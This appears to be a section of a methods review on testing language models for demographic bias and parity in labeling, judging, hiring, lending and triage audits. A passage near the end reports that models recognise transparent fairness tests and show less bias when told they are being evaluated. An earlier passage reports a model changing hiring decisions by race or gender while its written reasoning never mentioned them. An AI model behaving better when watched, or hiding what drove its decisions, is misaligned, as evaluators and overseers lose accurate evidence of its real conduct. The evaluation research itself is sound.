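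Other studies show that the conclusion can depend on the analysis. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares models' legal judgments with people's, rarely found significant demographic differences on a single question, but detected differences in all four demographic comparisons after pooling the questions and the models. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) reports only marginal differences by rater sex in how well models predict attractiveness ratings. The models agreed slightly better with women on a measure based on rank order, and with men on one based on the scores themselves.

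### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

The AltRA-Test, published in November 2026, checks whether a model can take the place of one human annotator, a person who labels data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, designed it for data in which different people label different items. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with three human labels for each.
2. Make a second set of labels by replacing one of the three with the model's label.
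3. Calculate the agreement in both sets, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times.

The model passes if replacing a person with the model lowers agreement by less than a margin in at least 95% of the repetitions. By default, the margin is a tenth of the humans' own disagreement, so it is 0.04 when human agreement is 0.60 and 0.08 when agreement is 0.20. The margin therefore comes from the data and is widest where people disagree most. In simulations, a model that gave random labels could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

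This is a non-inferiority test, so a model can pass by making the labels more consistent. Omar and colleagues also tried an equivalence version, which a model fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin. In simulations where the model was more accurate than the humans, the pass rate was 0.984 under the non-inferiority rule and 0.030 under the equivalence rule.

Despite that drop, the equivalence version is the right test when researchers want to preserve the variety of human opinion, because a model that makes the labels more uniform is a poor substitute for people and should fail. If each item has one correct label, a model that makes fewer mistakes than people is welcome, and non-inferiority is the right test. The equivalence version also needs much more data. Even with a slightly wider margin, a model exactly as accurate as the humans passed only 36% of the time with 200 items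 and 52% with 300.

### A test that favors the larger group

Both versions measure how much the annotators agree, which doesn't show whose views the model reproduces. Omar and colleagues simulated ten annotators in two groups that had different correct answers for each item. When one group was much larger, a model that labeled like that group usually passed, even if it was somewhat less accurate than the group's members. A model that labeled like the smaller group rarely passed, even if it reproduced that group's views more accurately than its own members did. This advantage disappeared when the groups were the same size.

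In this test, most of the other labels in each panel come from the larger group, so a model that labels like the smaller group lowers the agreement. The equivalence version may not solve this problem. If a pool has nine people from one group and one from another, a model that labels like one of the nine barely changes the agreement, so it could pass both versions of the test.

The researchers address this by running the test within each group. They tried it on DICES, dividing the 123 raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with the whole pool: Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. Only Gemma passed in every group. The other three failed among the 22 Latinx raters, and one also failed in two other groups.

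Omar and colleagues conclude that testing each group separately reveals a misalignment that the pooled test averages out. All the failures were narrow, however, so the evidence for this conclusion is weak and "insufficient information" may be a better verdict.

The test was also harder to pass in the Latinx group. These raters agreed with one another more than raters in any other group (0.25), and a model had to keep their agreement above 0.175. Among White raters, who agreed least (0.14), agreement only had to stay above 0.054. A model could therefore match both groups' views equally well and pass the test in only one group.

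A pass also says little about Latinx people in general, because the test resamples conversations and labels but not the 22 raters.

### Checking that the answers are equally good

Researchers often test AI judges by changing something that should not affect the score. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added favorable or unfavorable cues to 4,500 answers and had seven judges score them from 1 to 10. One unfavorable cue was a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. If such a change also makes the answer worse, the judge should lower its score, so researchers have to show that the quality stayed the same before they call the lower score bias.

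Two of the changes, to wordiness and tone, involved rewriting the answer. Xu and colleagues had six computer science graduate students compare 250 pairs of original and rewritten answers for each change. Three students rated each pair on factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning equal. None of the eight average ratings differed significantly from 3. The researchers note that the lack of a significant difference isn't evidence of equal quality, so they also ran TOST with a margin of 0.30 points, and all eight ratings passed.

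They then repeated the check with three raters for four changes that only added a note or citation markers to the original wording. The table compares people's overall ratings with the effect of the unfavorable cues on one judge, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Type of cue | Change in the judge's score | People's overall rating (3 = equal) |
|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers' opinions | −1.56 | 2.97 |
| The author's social group | −0.94 | 2.98 |
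| Citations and evidence | −0.79 | 2.96 |
| Wordiness | −0.60 | 2.94 |
| Whether anyone had revised the answer | −0.57 | 2.99 |
| Tone | −0.07 | 2.97 |

The 0.30 margin alone would have been too wide. Adjusted for the length of the two scales, it equals about 0.7 points on the judge's scale, which is more than the 0.60-point drop for wordiness. But the data are much more precise than the margin required. Even for wordiness, which had the lowest rating, the 90% interval reaches only about 0.12 points below 3, or roughly 0.3 points on the judge's scale. A loss of quality that small could explain at most about half of the judge's drop.

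This argument has a gap. In describing the check, Xu and colleagues don't say how many of the 250 pairs had the favorable version and how many the unfavorable one. If the check mixed the two, a loss of quality in one could have canceled a gain in the other. But the altered answer was rated worse in only 6.3% of the overall ratings for wordiness. Even if half the pairs were unfavorable and received all of those ratings, only about one in eight of their ratings would be "worse". An average drop of 0.60 would then require the judge to take nearly 5 points off each answer rated worse and nothing off the rest.

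The check doesn't show that people would have been fairer than the judge, because the students saw both versions of an answer and could tell that the text was identical or nearly identical. The judge saw one version at a time, and a person shown the answers that way might also have trusted the note about other reviewers.

Claims that a judge or reward model favors a group need the same kind of check. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that the race and gender of the people in a picture predict the scores it gets from image reward models. It compares versions of an image that show people of different races or genders, but the versions often differ in earrings, facial hair or background too. If human raters found the versions equally good to within a stated margin, those details would be a less plausible explanation for the gaps in scores. The raters should come from more than one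 group, because a few graduate students can show only that the images look equally good to people like them.

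## Whether a finding of no difference holds outside the test

A narrow confidence interval supports a parity claim only for the kind of test that produced it. An employer will use different résumés, different instructions and perhaps a newer model, and any of these can change the result. Audits of language models in hiring show how much results can vary. Some find that models favor women and minority applicants, some find that models penalize them, and some find no difference.

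### Hiring audits that disagree

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports different results for different models tested with the same design. Each of the 14 models received 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job postings. The two applicants in a pair differed only in name, one typical of Black Americans and one of White Americans, and the model decided whether to advance each to a phone interview.

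| Model | Released | Gap in success rate, White minus Black, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6-point gap that a field experiment found among large US employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black applicants and none significantly favored White applicants.

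For the other four models, the data support a parity claim within this design. The published counts of pairs with differing decisions imply that each model's 90% interval extends at most about 0.4 points from its estimate. All four would therefore pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 point.

A small change to the prompt can undo a finding of no difference. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés and instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the racial gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

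Asking those three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but instructing them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the diversity language from Meta's text made little difference. The models' explanations did not reveal the gap. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its written reasoning.

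Other audits find that models penalize some groups. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models favored women but disadvantaged Black men. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used anonymized résumés with only subtle cultural markers, and models tended to rank Chinese and Caucasian candidates highest and Indian and Malay candidates lowest.

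These audits differ in their models, résumés, signals of group membership and questions all at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

### Rating one at a time or ranking side by side

Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, kept the models and materials the same and varied the question. The materials were 600 fictional appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, with names that signaled race and gender. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, or divided $10,000 among them. In this table, a positive number means that the models favored the group over White claimants:

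| Group | Rating, in points (95% interval) | Ranking, in positions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No detectable difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to +0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

An auditor who used only ratings would conclude that the models favor minorities, and one who used only rankings would conclude that they penalize some of them. But ratings and rankings give significant results in opposite directions only for Asian claimants, and all the effects are small. The largest rating advantage is about 2% of the distance from the lowest rating to the highest.

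How Lukk presented the appeals also mattered. When only the names differed, the median model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also described different circumstances, it split the money equally in only 2% of the comparisons by race, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Some of that increase may be noise, because varied circumstances make the amounts less predictable and Lukk's average counts the size of each gap but not its direction.

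### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, by Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran (September 2026), tests whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. The researchers sent 40,726 requests to two open models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, and three commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. They took 12 nameless profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) and combined every profile with 40 names, ten for each of four racial groups.

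The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four applications at a time. In some lists the four applications were identical except for the name. In others they also differed in quality, which disguised the purpose of the test.

The main test, which the researchers fixed in advance, was whether a Black name had a different effect on ratings than on rankings in hiring. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. That interval includes a reversal of the size Lukk reported, so the test is inconclusive.

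The researchers also planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups in three areas and three question formats. None was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In lending, Black names raised ratings by 0.045 points (interval 0.016 to 0.074). That implies a p-value of roughly 0.003, which would be significant on its own but not after correction for 36 comparisons. The hiring estimate was almost the same, at 0.047 points (0.002 to 0.092).

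Vohra and Ravikiran report the hiring result as below the correction threshold, not as zero, and acknowledge that the data are compatible with a small, consistent advantage for Black names. They base their argument on equivalence tests rather than on the 36 non-significant results.

### What the equivalence tests exclude

The equivalence margins were two of Lukk's published effects: 0.090 rating points for Black versus White claimants and 0.067 rank positions for Asian versus White claimants. Passing the equivalence test therefore shows only that a disparity is smaller than the one Lukk found.

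| Black and White names in hiring | Estimated gap | Largest gap in the 90% interval | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.047 points | 0.084 | 0.090 | Pass |
| Ranking, first sample | 0.03 positions | 0.174 | 0.067 | Insufficient information |
| Ranking, with added data | 0.008 positions | 0.052 | 0.067 | Pass |

For rankings in lending and triage, the researchers report detection floors of 0.132 and 0.232 positions and say that a penalty of 0.067 is neither detected nor excluded. The floors are minimum detectable effects, not results of an equivalence test, but the standard errors lead to the same conclusion. In lending, the 90% interval extends 0.077 positions on either side of the estimate, so no result could have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.067. The triage interval is even wider.

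The pass for hiring rankings needs more scrutiny because the researchers gave each model 600 more lists of four candidates after seeing the first estimate. Testing again after a failure gives a system another chance to pass by luck, so the risk of a wrong pass can exceed 5%. The researchers disclose this and report the new lists separately. Those lists alone show a gap of 0.005 positions, with a 95% interval from −0.054 to +0.064. They would pass with a p-value of about 0.02, which removes most of the concern about retesting.

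The researchers also changed their statistical model during the analysis. The original model allowed for variation between names, and its interval for the new lists was five times as wide as for the first sample, even though there were four times as many lists. They concluded that this model couldn't separate the effect of a name from the effect of race, so they reanalyzed all the lists with a model that clusters the errors by list. Their explanation for the wide interval is plausible, since leaving out any one name changed the main results by no more than 0.02 standard deviations. Still, the conclusion about hiring depends on a choice they made after seeing the data.

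Vohra and Ravikiran say that they bound "any" ranking penalty in hiring, but their interval compares only Black and White names. Lukk found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants and none for Black claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran's evidence about Asian names in hiring is weak, because their estimate of how much the treatment of those names differs between ratings and rankings has an interval from −0.29 to +0.24 standard deviations.

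The two studies' results for ratings are largely consistent. The equivalence test treats Lukk's 0.090 as an exact figure, but the interval around that estimate runs from 0.05 to 0.14. The difference between 0.090 and 0.047 is 0.043, with a standard error of about 0.03, so the same true advantage could have produced both results.

The strongest apparent evidence of parity comes from the yes-or-no decisions, where shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2, well within a margin of 1 point. The models made only 600 decisions for each race, so the gap amounts to about one decision. If the decisions had been independent, the standard error would have been nearly 3 points instead of 0.17. The narrow interval therefore implies that the models gave almost every résumé the same answer whatever the name.

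The models may ignore names, or, with only 12 résumés, the test may have included hardly any borderline ones. In the police dispatch audit, every large shift came from calls for which the right priority was unclear, so an audit of only clear cases would have missed them all.

### Planting a disparity

A finding of no difference is worth little if the analysis couldn't have detected one. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran inserted disparities of known size into the triage rankings and ran their usual analysis on the altered data:

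| Planted disparity, in standard deviations | Recovered (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.17) |
| 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
| 0.25 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.25) |
| 0.50 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62) |

The analysis reliably detected disparities of 0.25 and above. For the two smaller disparities, the estimates were about right, but the intervals included zero. The disputed ranking penalty of 0.067 positions is only about 0.06 standard deviations, so an analyst who found no penalty in these rankings couldn't rule out one of that size. The researchers acknowledge this and consider the equivalence tests their best evidence.

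Planting a disparity in the data also tests only whether the analysis can find it. It can't show whether the models associated the names with race, or whether the prompts could have revealed a bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original aid appeals through the same five models. The ratings favored Black claimants by 0.193 points (−0.133 to +0.544), and the rankings put Asian claimants 0.064 positions lower (from 0.173 lower to 0.044 higher). Both estimates are in the same direction as Lukk's. Vohra and Ravikiran conjecture that something in the aid appeals produces the reversal. They are right to be cautious, because both intervals include zero.

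### The order of the list and the wording of the question

Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero, so the data can't show which is larger, but a candidate's place in the list mattered about as much as any group difference in the study.

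Vohra and Ravikiran balanced the order of applicants, so it didn't bias their comparison of groups. But an employer's software might list applicants alphabetically or by time of application. If one group tended to appear earlier, a model that ignored names could still favor that group by preferring applicants listed earlier.

Whether a test allows ties may also affect its result. Vohra and Ravikiran let the models give equal ranks, because a model that must order identical applications can only choose arbitrarily. They accept that part of Lukk's reversal may come from forcing an order. But forced choices can also reveal a real preference. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) tested how models respond to academics who request things such as paywalled articles. In a pilot, the models approved every request they judged one at a time. When they had to choose between two people, two small models favored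 the one from the Global North, Gemma 85% of the time and Llama 70%. An employer with one vacancy also has to choose, so an audit that allows ties may not show what the employer's system will do.

Rewording the instructions had almost no effect on the gap between ratings for Black and White names when the researchers compared ratings of the same résumés. One new wording had at first seemed to create a large bias, with average ratings of 3.01 for résumés with Black names and 3.43 for those with White names. But a scheduling error had given the two groups different résumés, and the original wording produced almost the same gap on them (2.96 against 3.39).

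The researchers also had the models submit decisions through function calls, the structured commands that software uses, and concluded that this "changes nothing". For shortlisting, that conclusion treats a failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none. The gap was 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to +4.2, so the result is inconclusive with a margin of 2 points.

### When the model recognizes a test

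A model that can tell it is being tested for bias might behave better than it would in use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their earlier requests and asked what the purpose had been:

| Type of list | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 89% |
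| Applications of varying quality, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Applications of varying quality, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The multiple-choice question greatly overstated how often the models recognized the disguised lists as fairness tests, probably because it offered "a test of fairness" as an answer. The models chose that answer just as often for lists in which race didn't vary. In their own words, they almost never described the disguised lists that way, but they usually recognized the transparent ones.

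The models also gave equal ranks to all four candidates in every transparent list. Lukk suggests that equal treatment in transparent tests may reflect such recognition, because the models split money equally when only names differed but rarely when only the cause of need differed. The new study has a better control, since a cause of need is a plausible reason to give someone more money and a hobby isn't. The models tied every list of identical applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. Equal ranks are also the correct answer for equal applications, so the ties don't indicate a hidden preference or show how the models treat applicants whose qualifications differ.

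There is separate evidence that recognizing a test can reduce bias. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced measured bias in almost all the models shown. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) also finds that test-like prompts change measured gender bias, but offers a simpler explanation. Such prompts may resemble bias tests in the training data, and the model may respond as it learned to respond to those. Either way, passing an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use, so evaluators should rely more on disguised tests.

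### Names are only one cue

A confidence interval accounts for whatever varied in the sample, such as the résumés and names, but not for what every test case had in common. For example, every test case in the study by Vohra and Ravikiran signaled race only through a name, while real applications contain many other clues to race.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of clue to a user's race: first names, African American English, earlier conversations, and an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male". Three models gave advice on health, salaries and the law. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two clues produced clear racial disparities in opposite directions. Names usually produced almost no disparity.

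One reason may be that the models often didn't connect the name with a race. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users from their first names 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names, and from explicit statements 99% of the time. This is less of a concern for the hiring study, because its applicants also had surnames. Morla and colleagues found that the intended race could be recovered almost perfectly from the full names in their benchmark, but Vohra and Ravikiran didn't check this for their own names and models.

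In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) stated each applicant's race and gender outright. In hiring, eighteen models rated Black applicants 1.14 points higher than White applicants on a scale from 0 to 100 (interval 0.67 to 1.61). The models also favored Black applicants in credit and rental housing, and they favored women in all three settings.

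Chupilkin presents this as unequal treatment, while Vohra and Ravikiran present their result as an absence of detectable bias, even though the effects are about the same size. An advantage of 0.047 points on a scale from 1 to 5 is 1.2% of the range, and 1.14 points out of 100 is 1.1%. The comparison is rough because models use the two scales differently. Part of the conflict among audits therefore comes from how researchers describe a small effect, and would disappear if they reported its size against a common margin.

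### Other prompts, newer models and real employers

Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit "certifies the interface and wording it tests". A company description in the prompt produced gaps of up to 11 points for Karvonen and Marks. Vohra and Ravikiran's short prompts contained no such description, so passing with them doesn't predict passing with one included. The wording of the job advertisement can also affect the result. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive wording led six models to recommend White candidates less than others, and subtly exclusionary wording lowered scores for every group, but more for non-White candidates.

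No audit can cover every prompt, but an employer only needs to test the prompt, model settings and kinds of résumé it actually uses. It can repeat the test when any of these or the model changes. Between 2023 and 2026, the OpenAI models in the study by Gao and colleagues went from favoring White applicants to favoring Black applicants to showing no detectable gap, so a result for one version is poor evidence about the next.

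Even a good test of screening can miss disparities that arise earlier. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) reports on experiments in which gender bias accumulated as models wrote résumés, screened candidates and recommended salaries. An audit that swaps names on identical résumés can't detect differences that a model introduces when it writes résumés.

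Records of real decisions avoid these problems, but combining them can hide disparities. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied 4 million applications to 156 employers that used screening algorithms from one vendor. About 26% of the applications from Black applicants went to positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on them by the standards of US employment law. Earlier research found little adverse impact because it combined all of a vendor's data, which averaged out the disparities in some positions.
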